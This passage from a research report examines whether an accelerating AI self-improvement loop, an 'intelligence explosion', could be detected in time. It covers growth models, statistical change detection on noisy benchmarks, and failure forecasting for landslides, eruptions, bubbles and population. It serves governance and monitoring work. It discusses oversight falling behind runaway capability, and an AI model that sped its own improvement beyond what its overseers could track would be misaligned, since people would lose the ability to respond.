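Capability may also have a ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and today's kinds of chip and neural network may reach their limits far below what physics allows. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge. A loop could stall much earlier because of weaknesses in the system that started it.

Ord models a ceiling by subtracting a damping term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels all growth. A simple version multiplies the growth rate by (1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling:

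growth rate = c·A^ε·(1 − A/K)

This produces an S-curve, and its early part looks like a runaway because A/K is close to zero there. With an exponent of 0.39, the growth rate keeps rising until A reaches 28% of the ceiling, which is less than two doublings from the top. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting capability, the growth rate peaks at about 6.5 times its original value, short of a tenfold increase. But after a year, when software is about 26 times better than at the start, that ceiling has lowered the growth rate by less than 3%, too little for any realistic measurement to detect. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting capability, the growth rate does reach ten times its original value, only about three days later than it would with no ceiling.

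Returns can also decline gradually. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, with r starting at its median of 1.2, acceleration lasts for only a sixth of the doublings up to the ceiling, or about six doublings if the ceiling is 11 powers of ten away. Under the standard equation, with β close to 1, those six doublings would raise the pace by only about 50%. An observer could therefore correctly detect the acceleration and still be wrong to expect the pace to increase tenfold.

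Bottlenecks have a similar effect, because progress comes to depend on whatever AI is not improving. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary parts, each using half the computing power. If AI cuts one part's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency at most doubles. Some parts are also close to their limits. For example, code that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls unless AI begins to help with the remaining part.

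Computing power is the most disputed bottleneck. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024. If millions of automated researchers had to share the same chips, many would be waiting for results. The severity of the bottleneck depends on how far extra research labour can make up for scarce chips, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to estimate this was inconclusive. Some new algorithms may also help only in larger training runs. In the most extreme case they consider, capability stops rising unless computing power keeps growing. AI companies can buy more chips as their revenue grows, so this bottleneck could ease, but more slowly than software can improve.

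A bottleneck is most useful for warning if it appears early. An observer who saw progress stall after a single spurt would learn something about the loop's limits. A bottleneck that takes effect only at twenty times today's pace would not show up in the data before progress reached ten times today's pace.

Some measures can also make a ceiling look like a blow-up. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which goes to infinity when accuracy reaches 100%. He describes METR's time horizon, which tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, as somewhat similar. It could become infinite if a system did one range of computer tasks perfectly but still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

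Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up unless the observer already knows the form of the growth law, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at every future level of capability. Evidence of rising returns still counts in favour of an explosion, but it also matters how returns have been changing and how short each generation can become.

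### Why a finite climb can still be too fast

People could still run out of time if growth stays finite. Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion includes finite curves. Ord uses a deliberately mild case in which AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else. The curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress. Faster progress could also mean a larger jump with each new model, leaving fewer chances to learn from the problems of intermediate systems.

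This reply is correct for distant ceilings, which have almost no effect on when the pace becomes extreme. It is weaker for long delays. In the numerical example, the pace takes less than seven months to rise from twofold to tenfold without a delay, but about 21 months with a three-month delay. Even if the twelve-month response considered earlier began as soon as the pace had doubled, it would finish before the pace reached tenfold only in the delayed case.

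More time may still not be enough, because safeguards have to keep up with capability. Li and colleagues construct an example in which a company moves a growing share of its automated researchers from improving AI to overseeing it. The shift is just large enough to turn a blow-up into steady exponential growth, so a tenfold pace never arrives. But oversight research has weaker returns than capability research, and its output grows only about half as fast. The ratio of oversight to capability therefore falls towards zero, even though almost every researcher eventually works on oversight.

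Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that by default there will be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Some measures, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before an explosion starts. That work would have to begin just as early even if we had proof that the curve will eventually flatten.

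## When acceleration can be told apart from steady growth

The times calculated so far assume that the observer knows which law growth follows. A real observer has to work this out from data while growth continues to accelerate.

A test for acceleration can produce a false alarm when growth is steady or a missed alarm when growth is accelerating. The test's power is its chance of detecting real acceleration, so a test that misses 5% of such cases has 95% power. Accepting more of one error can reduce the other, but reducing both takes more or better data.

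### Why one fast doubling proves little

Suppose software doubles every 4.5 months on average, and each doubling comes from a single idea that arrives at a random time, as in the random-ideas model described earlier. If the growth exponent is 0.39, the next doubling should take 3.4 months on average. But even if growth is steady, 53% of waits are 3.4 months or shorter, so a doubling that arrives this early is almost no evidence of acceleration.

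The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if growth is accelerating, divided by their probability if growth is steady. For a wait of exactly 3.4 months the ratio is 1.03, which is very weak evidence of acceleration. Ratios from independent waits multiply, so their logarithms add, and many waits that each slightly favor acceleration can together provide strong evidence. A detector therefore keeps a running total of the logarithms and reports acceleration when the total is large enough. An observation's information is the average amount it adds to the total when growth is accelerating.

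### A test that sees every idea

Li and colleagues calculate how much evidence an almost ideally placed observer would need. This observer records the exact arrival time of every idea, starting on the day acceleration would begin. The observer knows the baseline rate at which ideas arrive, and also knows the increment, ℓ, by which each idea would raise the logarithm of that rate if growth were accelerating. After a fixed number of ideas, the observer decides once between two hypotheses:

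- Steady growth: ideas keep arriving at the baseline rate.
- Accelerating growth: after k ideas, the rate is e^(kℓ) times the baseline.

The first few ideas give almost no information about which hypothesis is right, because both predict nearly the same waits between ideas. After k ideas, the predicted rates differ by kℓ on a log scale, and the wait for the next idea adds about (kℓ)²/2 of information. The total over n ideas is roughly ℓ²n³/6, and about half of it comes from the last fifth of the ideas.

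A reliable decision needs a certain total, whatever the increment. So n³ must be proportional to 1/ℓ², and the number of ideas needed is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). For small increments, Li and colleagues prove that

ideas needed ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

where z depends on the permitted error rate. If both false and missed alarms may occur at most 5% of the time, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19.

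If each idea adds an increment one-eighth the size, it thus takes four times as many ideas to tell acceleration from steady growth. But at the same overall pace of progress, ideas that small arrive about eight times as often, so telling the two apart takes roughly half the time.

### How the size of ideas affects the warning

The next table applies the test to the earlier example, with an exponent of 0.39 and an initial pace equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. Li and colleagues calculated the number of ideas exactly instead of using the approximation above. The pace at the decision and the time left before a tenfold pace follow from their figures.

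| Each idea improves software by | Ideas needed | Average time to the decision | Pace at the decision | Average time left to the blow-up | Range containing 90% of outcomes | Average time left to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times the start | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months | 8.4 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months | 3.9 months |
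| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months | none |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 5 | 24.9 months | 90 times | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months | none |

If progress consists of many small ideas, this observer can recognise the acceleration before the pace has doubled, with most of the time still left. If progress consists of doublings, the observer reaches 95% reliability only after the pace has increased more than tenfold, so even perfect records and a known baseline give no warning of a tenfold pace.

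Changing the error rate doesn't help much. With doublings, Li and colleagues find that eight ideas are enough if the observer accepts an error rate of 6.4%, and this brings the decision forward by about two weeks. With 1% ideas, the approximate formula implies that accepting a 20% error rate would bring the decision forward by about two months, while insisting on 1% would delay it by a little over one month.

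These delays come from chance, which averages out over many small ideas but not over a few large ones. Infrequent reports therefore delay detection much less than progress that comes in large steps. Suppose software improves in 1% steps, but the observer hears only when each doubling is complete, which takes about 70 steps. By a rough calculation, the observer could still tell acceleration from steady growth after the second doubling, about seven months in. So an outsider who sees only occasional model releases could still detect acceleration early, provided that each release combines many small improvements and the release dates track them closely.

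Li and colleagues add that no analysis of the same record, or of a coarser version of it, can beat the limit in the table. A capability index computed from that record adds no information about acceleration. An observer with other kinds of evidence could do better.

### Unknown baseline and unknown strength

Real observers know less than this. For example, they may not know the baseline rate, in which case they can only compare later waits with earlier ones in the same record. If acceleration had already begun when the record started, the early waits are also slightly short, which hides part of the difference. Li and colleagues estimate, but have not proved, that this observer needs about 1.59 times as many ideas as one who knows the baseline. For 1% ideas, the number needed rises from 130 to about 206, and the time left at the decision falls from 10.1 months to about 7.5. For 10% ideas,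 the time left falls from 5.6 months to about 2.9, of which only about 1.2 come before the tenfold pace.

The observer may also not know how strong the acceleration would be. In that case, no fixed number of ideas is enough to detect every possible acceleration, because an increment close enough to zero produces almost the same data as steady growth. The designer of a detector has to choose the weakest acceleration worth catching and accept that the detector will often miss anything weaker. This is tolerable for a warning system because weaker acceleration leaves more time.

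Deciding what counts as an idea is also difficult. Li and colleagues recount that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its internal models, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Someone counting ideas could defend either 372 or 719, and neither number would measure how much the results improved AI research.

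### Unknown onset and repeated looks

The test can also be run only once, at a time chosen in advance, and the date when acceleration would have begun must be known. Someone monitoring AI progress doesn't know when acceleration might start and will want to check the data every month. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Successive checks use mostly the same data, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

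Statisticians study this problem as change-point detection. The review *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that when the date of the change is simply unknown, a single false-alarm probability is not well defined. Designers instead specify the average time between false alarms, then try to minimize the delay in detecting a real change.

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, devised by the statistician E. S. Page. Suppose an index of AI capability normally gains one point a month, with a standard deviation of one point, and the observer wants to catch a doubling of the pace. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, tunes the method by setting the reference value at half the shift to be caught, which here is half a point above the normal gain. Each month the observer subtracts 1.5 from the gain, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero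 if it becomes negative. Gains of 2.4, 0.9, 2.8 and 3.1 points would take the total to 0.9, 0.3, 1.6 and 3.2. The observer raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, here five points.

A table from JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives the performance of a CUSUM with these settings. If one reading arrives each month, the figures are:

| Change in the monthly gain | Average time to an alarm |
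|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 months |
| 25% faster | 139 months |
| 50% faster | 38 months |
| 100% faster | 10.4 months |

A detector that gives a false alarm about once every 39 years takes ten months to detect that progress has doubled in speed, and more than three years to detect a 50% increase. Tuning it to a smaller increase would shorten the longer delays, but they would still be long.

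Better arithmetic can't get round this. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how he judged detectors in 1971 by their average delay in the worst case. He showed that CUSUM is nearly optimal by this standard when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides later proved it exactly optimal. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, give the approximate delay:

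delay ≈ log(average time between false alarms) / information per reading

For a shift of δ standard deviations, the information per reading is δ²/2. The formula gives about 12 months for the doubled pace, close to the 10.4 in the table. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds less than five months to the delay, but halving the shift quadruples it.

In a self-improvement loop, the pace would rise slowly at first and then faster, rather than shift suddenly to a new constant level. Liang and colleagues extend change-detection theory to changes that grow after an unknown onset, and test their method on pandemic monitoring, where infections grow roughly exponentially at the start of a new wave. They prove that the shortest achievable detection delay is approximately the time the accumulated information takes to reach the logarithm of the average time between false alarms.

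If the pace of the invented index above starts to follow a hyperbola that blows up after 24 months, this result implies that enough evidence for an alarm has accumulated by month 16. The pace has then tripled, and 5.6 months remain before it reaches ten times its starting value. About half of the evidence arrives in months 15 and 16. The alarm could come in month 12 if the random variation were half as large, and in month 20 if it were twice as large. These dates treat an approximation for rare false alarms as exact and assume that the observer knows what shape the acceleration would take.

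Looking for a growing change also takes more computation. CUSUM needs only its latest total, but a detector for growing changes has to recheck many possible onset dates whenever a reading arrives. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a third reading moves the most likely onset back from the second reading to the first. An observer might learn both that acceleration had begun and that it had begun earlier than previously estimated.

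A change that fades is harder to detect. Liang and colleagues show that their guarantee of good detection no longer holds if the information per reading falls as quickly as 1/n, where n is the number of readings since the change. A growth spurt that soon meets a bottleneck could fade this way, but missing it would matter less because the pace would already be returning to normal.

### What noisy scores do to the warning

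So far the randomness has been in progress itself. Observers also make measurement errors, because benchmarks cover only some abilities and a model's score depends on how the test is run. The following calculation, which is original to this report and uses invented noise levels, illustrates how much harder such errors make it to tell acceleration from steady growth.

Under the standard equation, the logarithm of capability is −(1/ε)·log(1 − t/T), where t is the time since the start and T is the time of the blow-up. The first two terms of this expression are

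t/(εT) + t²/(2εT²)

Steady growth would give only the first term, a straight line. The second term bends the line upwards, with coefficient b = 1/(2εT²). An observer can fit a quadratic curve to the readings and test whether the estimate of b is clearly above zero.

Suppose there are m evenly spaced readings a year, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ. After t years, the standard error of the estimated bend is σ·√(180/(m·t⁵)). The observer reports acceleration when the estimate exceeds z standard errors. Setting b equal to that threshold and solving for t gives

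detection time ≈ (zσ·√(180/m) / b)^(2/5)

Let ε be 0.39, T two years, and m 12, with z at 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm. Then b is about 0.32. If σ is 0.1, so that a typical reading is off by about 10%, detection takes 15.8 months, which leaves about 8 months before the blow-up. If σ is 0.3, detection takes 24.5 months, which is after the blow-up.

The formula is too pessimistic because it keeps only the first two terms of the curve, and the real hyperbola bends much more sharply in its second year. It is too optimistic in another way, because it gives the date when the expected estimate just reaches the threshold. At that point, chance errors leave the actual estimate below the threshold about half the time, so the power is only 50%. For 95% power, the expected estimate has to be twice as far above zero.

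The next table corrects for both by fitting the quadratic to the full hyperbola:

| Error in each reading (σ) | Simple formula | Full curve, 50% power | Full curve, 95% power | Time left to a tenfold pace, at 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | month 12 | month 10 | month 12 | 9 months |
| 0.1 | month 16 | month 12 | month 15 | 7 months |
| 0.2 | month 21 | month 15 | month 18 | 4 months |
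| 0.3 | after the blow-up | month 17 | month 19 | 2 months |

With an error of 0.3, the simple formula is therefore too pessimistic in predicting no warning at all. A careful observer would probably get only about two months' warning before the tenfold pace. The table still assumes that the observer tests only once and that acceleration begins with the first reading. Testing every month and not knowing when acceleration began would each delay detection further.

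Cutting the measurement error sixfold, from 0.3 to 0.05, makes acceleration detectable only about seven months earlier. Taking readings four times as often helps as much as halving the error, but only if the new readings have independent errors. Running the same flawed benchmark every week would repeat its errors.

A long earlier record can help more than extra readings. In the calculation above, the observer must estimate the starting level, the starting pace and the bend from the same data. If the earlier trend were known precisely, the standard error of the bend would be six times smaller. That is the same improvement as cutting the error in every reading sixfold, but it holds only if the old trend would otherwise have continued.

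Measuring the growth rate directly is harder still. With an error of 0.1 in each reading, the difference between two readings a month apart has an error of about 0.14, while capability at the starting pace gains only about 0.11 a month. Jafari and colleagues propose calculating slopes over a moving window. A six-month window would reduce the error to about a fifth of the monthly gain, but it would give the average pace over those six months, not the current pace. They also suggest checking that estimates from two separate sets of benchmarks agree, which would help reveal errors that more readings from one set could not remove.

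### A detector tested on simulated benchmarks

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so no single one provides a long record. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on one scale, a method the Epoch Capabilities Index also uses. They then tested a way to detect acceleration on artificial data that resemble a real capabilities index.

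In the simulations, the models' abilities improved at a constant rate until a chosen date, when the rate suddenly increased. The detector used only the benchmark scores. It fitted two straight lines to the best models, estimated where the lines met, and reported an acceleration if the second was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, so acceleration at a single company could take longer to show up in an industry-wide index.

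But when Ho and colleagues simulated steady growth, the detector gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated. Even if the detector never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would rise to 83%. Ho and colleagues call their method fairly ad hoc and recommend treating its alarms as a reason to investigate.

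The two to three months is much shorter than the 12 to 15 months in the table above, even though the noise is similar. In Ho and colleagues' example, capability rises by 0.55 units a year and the error is 0.05 units, or about one month's progress. The error of 0.1 in the earlier illustration is also about one month's progress. Much of the difference arises because acceleration is easier to detect when the simulated pace doubles overnight after years of steady growth and the data contain about 60 models a year. The rest comes from tolerating many more false alarms. The shorter figure therefore doesn't indicate how quickly a reliable detector would notice a gradual acceleration.

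Real data also leave the shape of the growth uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a quadratic and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability. It judged the curves mainly by how well they predicted the next six months of data. Several curves performed well on the measures that showed acceleration, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. As Ord's argument about finite data would predict, the data showed a speed-up but not whether it was heading for a blow-up.

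The same study shows why failing to detect acceleration is weak evidence of steady growth. On one measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, a straight line fitted best. But the data began only about a year before the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI notes that the test had little power to detect a change with such a short baseline.

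More frequent model releases can also make progress look faster even if the underlying technology improves at the same rate. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with values filled in between releases so that periods with many releases would not count for more. It reached the same broad conclusions.

### What better measurement can buy

Better measurement helps most when progress consists of many small improvements, because the acceleration is then regular enough to detect early and errors in the scores are the main obstacle. Consistent benchmarks, more frequent tests, a long record of scores from before the acceleration, and access to a company's models before their release could each allow detection months earlier.

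It also helps to set a different threshold of evidence for each response. A government could use a sensitive detector to decide when to request more data, since a false alarm would do little harm, and require stronger evidence before taking an expensive measure. This lets some of the work begin before the evidence is conclusive, though it doesn't make the evidence arrive sooner.

If progress depends on a few large discoveries, however, even perfectly accurate benchmark scores cannot provide a warning that is both early and reliable, because the discoveries come at random times. Earlier warning would have to come from evidence other than past gains, such as partial results from research in progress or measurements of how much AI research already runs without human help.

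## The record of accelerating precursors in eruptions, landslides, markets and population

The detection limits so far come from equations and simulated data. Researchers have also fitted accelerating curves to data from real slopes, volcanoes, markets and world population, and extended the curves to predict when each would reach a critical point. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to judge how well the method works.

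### Reading a failure date off a graph

Rock and soil under a steady load often creep before they give way. Each small crack puts more stress on the material that is still intact, so the movement speeds up. In 1985 the Japanese researcher Teruki Fukuzono, who had made slopes fail under artificial rain, found a simple way to predict the collapse by plotting the inverse of the slope's speed against time. As the speed heads towards infinity, its inverse falls towards zero, often in nearly a straight line, and the forecast is the date at which that line would reach zero. The American geologist Barry Voight extended the idea to eruptions and other failures in 1988, and it became known as the failure forecast method.

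A standard test case is the landslide at Vaiont in northern Italy, which fell into a reservoir in October 1963 and sent a wave over the dam that killed about 2,000 people. In the record that researchers use, the slope collapsed on day 69. The readings below are invented, and follow an exact hyperbola that ends on the same day:

| Day | Speed (cm per day) | Inverse of the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
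| 39 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 49 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 57 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 63 | 10 | 0.10 |

Between day 9 and day 39, the inverse of the speed falls from 1 to 0.5. At that rate it would reach zero in another 30 days, so an observer on day 39 would forecast a collapse on day 69. A 10% error in the second reading would move the forecast to day 64 if the speed were read as 2.2 instead of 2, or to day 76 or 77 if it were read as 1.8.

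This applies the rule s/(k − 1), from the discussion of hyperbolic growth, to a hillside. For AI software that follows the standard equation, one would plot the current doubling time, which is proportional to the inverse of the growth rate and also falls in a straight line to zero.

Voight's own equation, dv/dt = K·v^α, is more general. Here v is the speed of movement or the number of earthquakes per day, and K is a constant. The equation has the same form as the standard equation, with speed in place of capability and α in place of 1 + ε. Observed values of α lie between 1 and 2. When α is 2, the inverse speed falls in a straight line. When α is 1, the speed grows exponentially and there is no failure date. For values in between, the observer has to know α to get the right date from the method.

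*Towards Landslide Predictions*, a study by the physicist Didier Sornette and colleagues, cut off the Vaiont data at various days before the collapse to imitate a forecast in real time. It compared Voight's method with two versions of a model of friction under the sliding rock, and the friction model gave good forecasts up to 20 days ahead. The study also examined La Clapière, a slope in the French Alps that accelerated during the 1980s and then slowed down without collapsing. The friction model could represent both the collapse and the slowdown. Voight's method extends a falling straight line until it reaches zero, so it would have given a failure date for La Clapière too.

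### How well the method forecasts eruptions

The first formal evaluation came more than twenty years after Voight's paper. In *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011) simulated sequences that followed Voight's equation apart from random noise and failed on day 1,000. They forecast the failure date from days 750, 850 and 950. Fitting a straight line to the inverse rates gave dates that varied widely and were too early on average. In the last third of the period, the method predicted failure too early in all 200 simulated records of rock deformation.

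Taking the inverse of noisy data causes this bias. Suppose the true speed on day 9 is 1 cm per day, and two instruments read 0.5 and 1.5. The readings average to the true speed, but their inverses, 2 and 0.67, average 1.33 instead of 1. On day 39, when the true speed is 2, the same errors give an average inverse of 0.53 instead of 0.5. A line through these averages therefore starts too high and falls too steeply, reaching zero on day 59, ten days early.

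Extrapolating AI doubling times would run into the same problem, since noise alone could make a blow-up look closer than it is. Bell and colleagues recommend fitting the curve to the rates themselves, using a realistic model of their errors. This removed nearly all the bias in the simulations. For earthquakes recorded before the September 1989 eruption of Mount Etna, it still forecast dates that were too early, but it did better than the straight-line method, which routinely gave dates that had already passed.

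Bell and colleagues supplied the exponent in advance. Their test also could not measure false alarms, because every sequence they used ended in failure. *Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation* (2018) points out that real forecasts can be much less certain than fits to complete records, because they extrapolate from fewer data. *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013) found larger errors on real eruptions than on synthetic data, especially close to the eruption, when a forecaster would hope for the most accuracy.

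Boué, Lesage and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method*, built a version that updates its forecast as each new reading arrives. For explosions at the Colima volcano in Mexico that followed a single, clean acceleration, it needed about 80% of the acceleration before the forecasts became reliable. The group then tested the method on 64 sequences of earthquakes before eruptions at three volcanoes, which Boué, Lesage and colleagues (2016), in *Performance of the ‘material Failure Forecast Method’ in real-time situations*, report as follows:

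| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Sequences with a pattern that suits the method | 62% of all sequences |
| Eruptions forecast successfully in hindsight | 50% of all eruptions |
| Eruptions forecast successfully with only the data available at the time | 36% of all eruptions |
| Successful real-time forecasts among those that met the group's reliability criteria | 83% of such forecasts |

A forecaster who waits until the reliability criteria are met is usually right, but misses nearly two thirds of eruptions. All 64 sequences ended in an eruption, so these figures leave out volcanoes that became restless and then calmed down.

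*First application of the failure forecast method to the GPS horizontal displacement* (2020) applied the method to the Campi Flegrei caldera near Naples, where the ground had been moving faster since 2011. It gave three groups of estimates for the chance of reaching the failure time within five years: 31–36%, 6–12% and at most 0.4%, corresponding to total ground movements of about 30, 20 and 10 centimetres respectively. The five years passed without an eruption, which is compatible with all three groups. Finding out which group was best would take many forecasts of this kind.

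Some failures show almost no usable acceleration beforehand. Mount Ontake in Japan erupted in September 2014 and killed more than 60 hikers. Earthquakes had increased about two weeks earlier but then became less frequent, and the tremor that led directly to the eruption began 11 minutes before it. Laboratory experiments suggest that the amount of warning depends partly on how uniform a material is. A rock full of pores and flaws breaks when many small cracks gradually join up, and the rate of cracking can be measured, but a uniform material can break from a single crack, which makes its failure inherently unpredictable. In the random-ideas model of AI research, the size of ideas similarly affects how much warning there is.

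### Dragon kings and market bubbles

Sornette thinks some of the largest extremes are more predictable than ordinary large events. A great earthquake seems to begin the same way as a small one but happens not to stop. If that is right, its beginning contains little information about its final size. In 2009 Sornette proposed the name "dragon kings" for extremes much larger than the distribution of smaller events would predict. One of his examples is Paris, which is far bigger than the sizes of other French cities suggest. He attributes dragon kings to special mechanisms, such as positive feedback, that play little part in smaller events. These mechanisms take time to build up, so he expects them to produce precursors.

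A runaway in AI would come from positive feedback, which makes it a natural candidate for a dragon king, an extreme event produced by a special mechanism. But a special mechanism doesn't guarantee an early signal. In the model by Li and colleagues, feedback is present from the first day but goes unrecognised until late if ideas are large. We also can't identify a dragon king by its size without smaller events of the same kind to compare it with.

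Sornette's best-known application is to financial bubbles. In the model that he developed with Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit, investors buy because the price is rising, which makes it rise further. The risk of a crash grows too, and investors who stay in the market require ever faster gains to compensate for it. The logarithm of the price then follows

ln p = A + (t_c − t)^m · [B + C·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) − φ)]

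where t_c is the critical time, m lies between 0 and 1, and B is negative. The price itself stays finite, but its growth rate goes to infinity at t_c. The cosine adds ups and downs that follow one another faster and faster as t_c approaches. In this model t_c is the most likely date for the bubble to end. It could also burst earlier or fade away without a crash.

Sornette has tested such models properly, by publishing forecasts in advance, and the results are mixed. On 10 July 2009 he and his colleagues predicted that the Shanghai stock market would most likely crash between 17 and 27 July. It peaked on 4 August, eight days after the window closed, and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of that month. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou had applied a related model to the falling American market and predicted a brief recovery, then a severe decline lasting into 2004. Share prices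 instead rose strongly from March 2003.

Published successes can mislead if researchers forget the failures or if a forecast moves the market. To avoid both problems, Sornette's group at ETH Zurich started the Financial Bubble Experiment in November 2009. The group first published only a digital fingerprint of each forecast document, then released the documents about six months later. Nobody could trade on the forecasts in the meantime, and any change to the text would have altered the fingerprint. The first two rounds covered eleven assets, which is too few for a precise success rate. If eight out of eleven forecasts were right, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 94%.

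Critics object that the formula is too flexible. It has seven adjustable numbers, and stock markets have had few great crashes to fit them to. David Brée and Nathan Joseph tested it in 2013 on eleven crashes in the Hong Kong market between 1970 and 2008. Only seven gave fitted numbers within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had described as typical of bubbles. Brée and Joseph also concluded that the formula does not follow from the proposed mechanism. They did find that the formula could have predicted the market's fall in the global financial crisis. On this evidence, accelerating prices are a reason to suspect a bubble, but they do not reliably show when it will end.

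### An infinite population on 13 November 2026

World population is the closest precedent for a hyperbola fitted to a self-reinforcing process on a global scale. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can cooperate. More people could therefore mean better technology and faster growth. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

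population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

Because the exponent is very close to 1, the doubling time on this curve is always about half the time left. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and that the formula implied doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

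The exact date was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculation had an error of plus or minus five and a half years. Rocha (2026), who knew von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster expected some form of self-regulation to stop the curve from continuing, and wanted people to limit population growth before scarce resources did.

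The next table compares the formula with later populations:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |

For three decades the forecast looked accurate, if slightly low. In 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in his *Papers on World Population*). The actual population fell below the curve only in the mid-1990s.

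The growth rate had peaked long before then, in 1963, at just over 2% a year, and it was below 1% by 2020, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). On the hyperbola it would have kept rising, to 2% in about 1977 and 10% in 2017. The population took about thirty years after the peak to fall behind the hyperbola because it started above the curve and was still growing quickly. An observer of AI who checked only whether capability was keeping up with a forecast curve could likewise miss the end of an acceleration. The growth rate would show the change earlier, though it is noisier.

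This also explains why sources give different dates for when population left the curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, and Gibbs quotes a historian who puts it around 1993. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, dates it to after 2000 because he fits a new hyperbola, which blows up in 2030, to more recent data. He plots the inverse of the population, much as Fukuzono plotted the inverse of a slope's speed. The points follow a nearly straight line for about two centuries, then bend away before reaching zero.

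The date of the blow-up was never as well determined as it seemed. Von Foerster's group calculated that Napoleon could have predicted it to within 30 years from the population data of his time, and Elizabeth I to within 110 years. But Yakovenko finds that growth before about 1700 followed a different, slower curve, with a blow-up in the year 3130, so an Elizabethan who fitted that curve would have been wrong by eleven centuries. Around 1700 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, with no sign in the older curve that it would. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

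Even population data up to 2000 fit a wide range of blow-up dates. Yakovenko recounts that Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A change of only 0.13 in the exponent moved the date by ten years, and the curve was about to stop fitting the data altogether.

Growth left the curve mainly because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for. It would have had to leave the curve eventually anyway, because with 25 years between generations, a population that doubles every five years needs about 64 surviving children per couple. Yakovenko suggests the human life span as the natural cutoff, since the hyperbola requires population to grow on ever shorter timescales. This is the same argument as the one about generation times in a self-improvement loop. An observer in 1960 could have used it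 to predict that the curve would break before 2026, but not that the growth rate would peak three years later.

What follows hyperbolic growth is also unclear. Yakovenko's adjusted curve peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion people, a figure that world population has probably already passed. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The underlying feedback may have continued as population growth slowed. Sandberg describes the systems theorist Francis Heylighen's suggestion that people switched from having many children to investing more in each one. If so, technology could keep accelerating while population levelled off, and anyone who measured only population would miss it.

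### What a first AI runaway would lack

The method works best on slopes and volcanoes where instruments take readings daily or continuously, the physics of failure is fairly well understood, and there are many earlier cases to learn from. AI could come close to meeting the first condition, because companies can test their internal models as often as they like, although outsiders mostly have to wait for releases.

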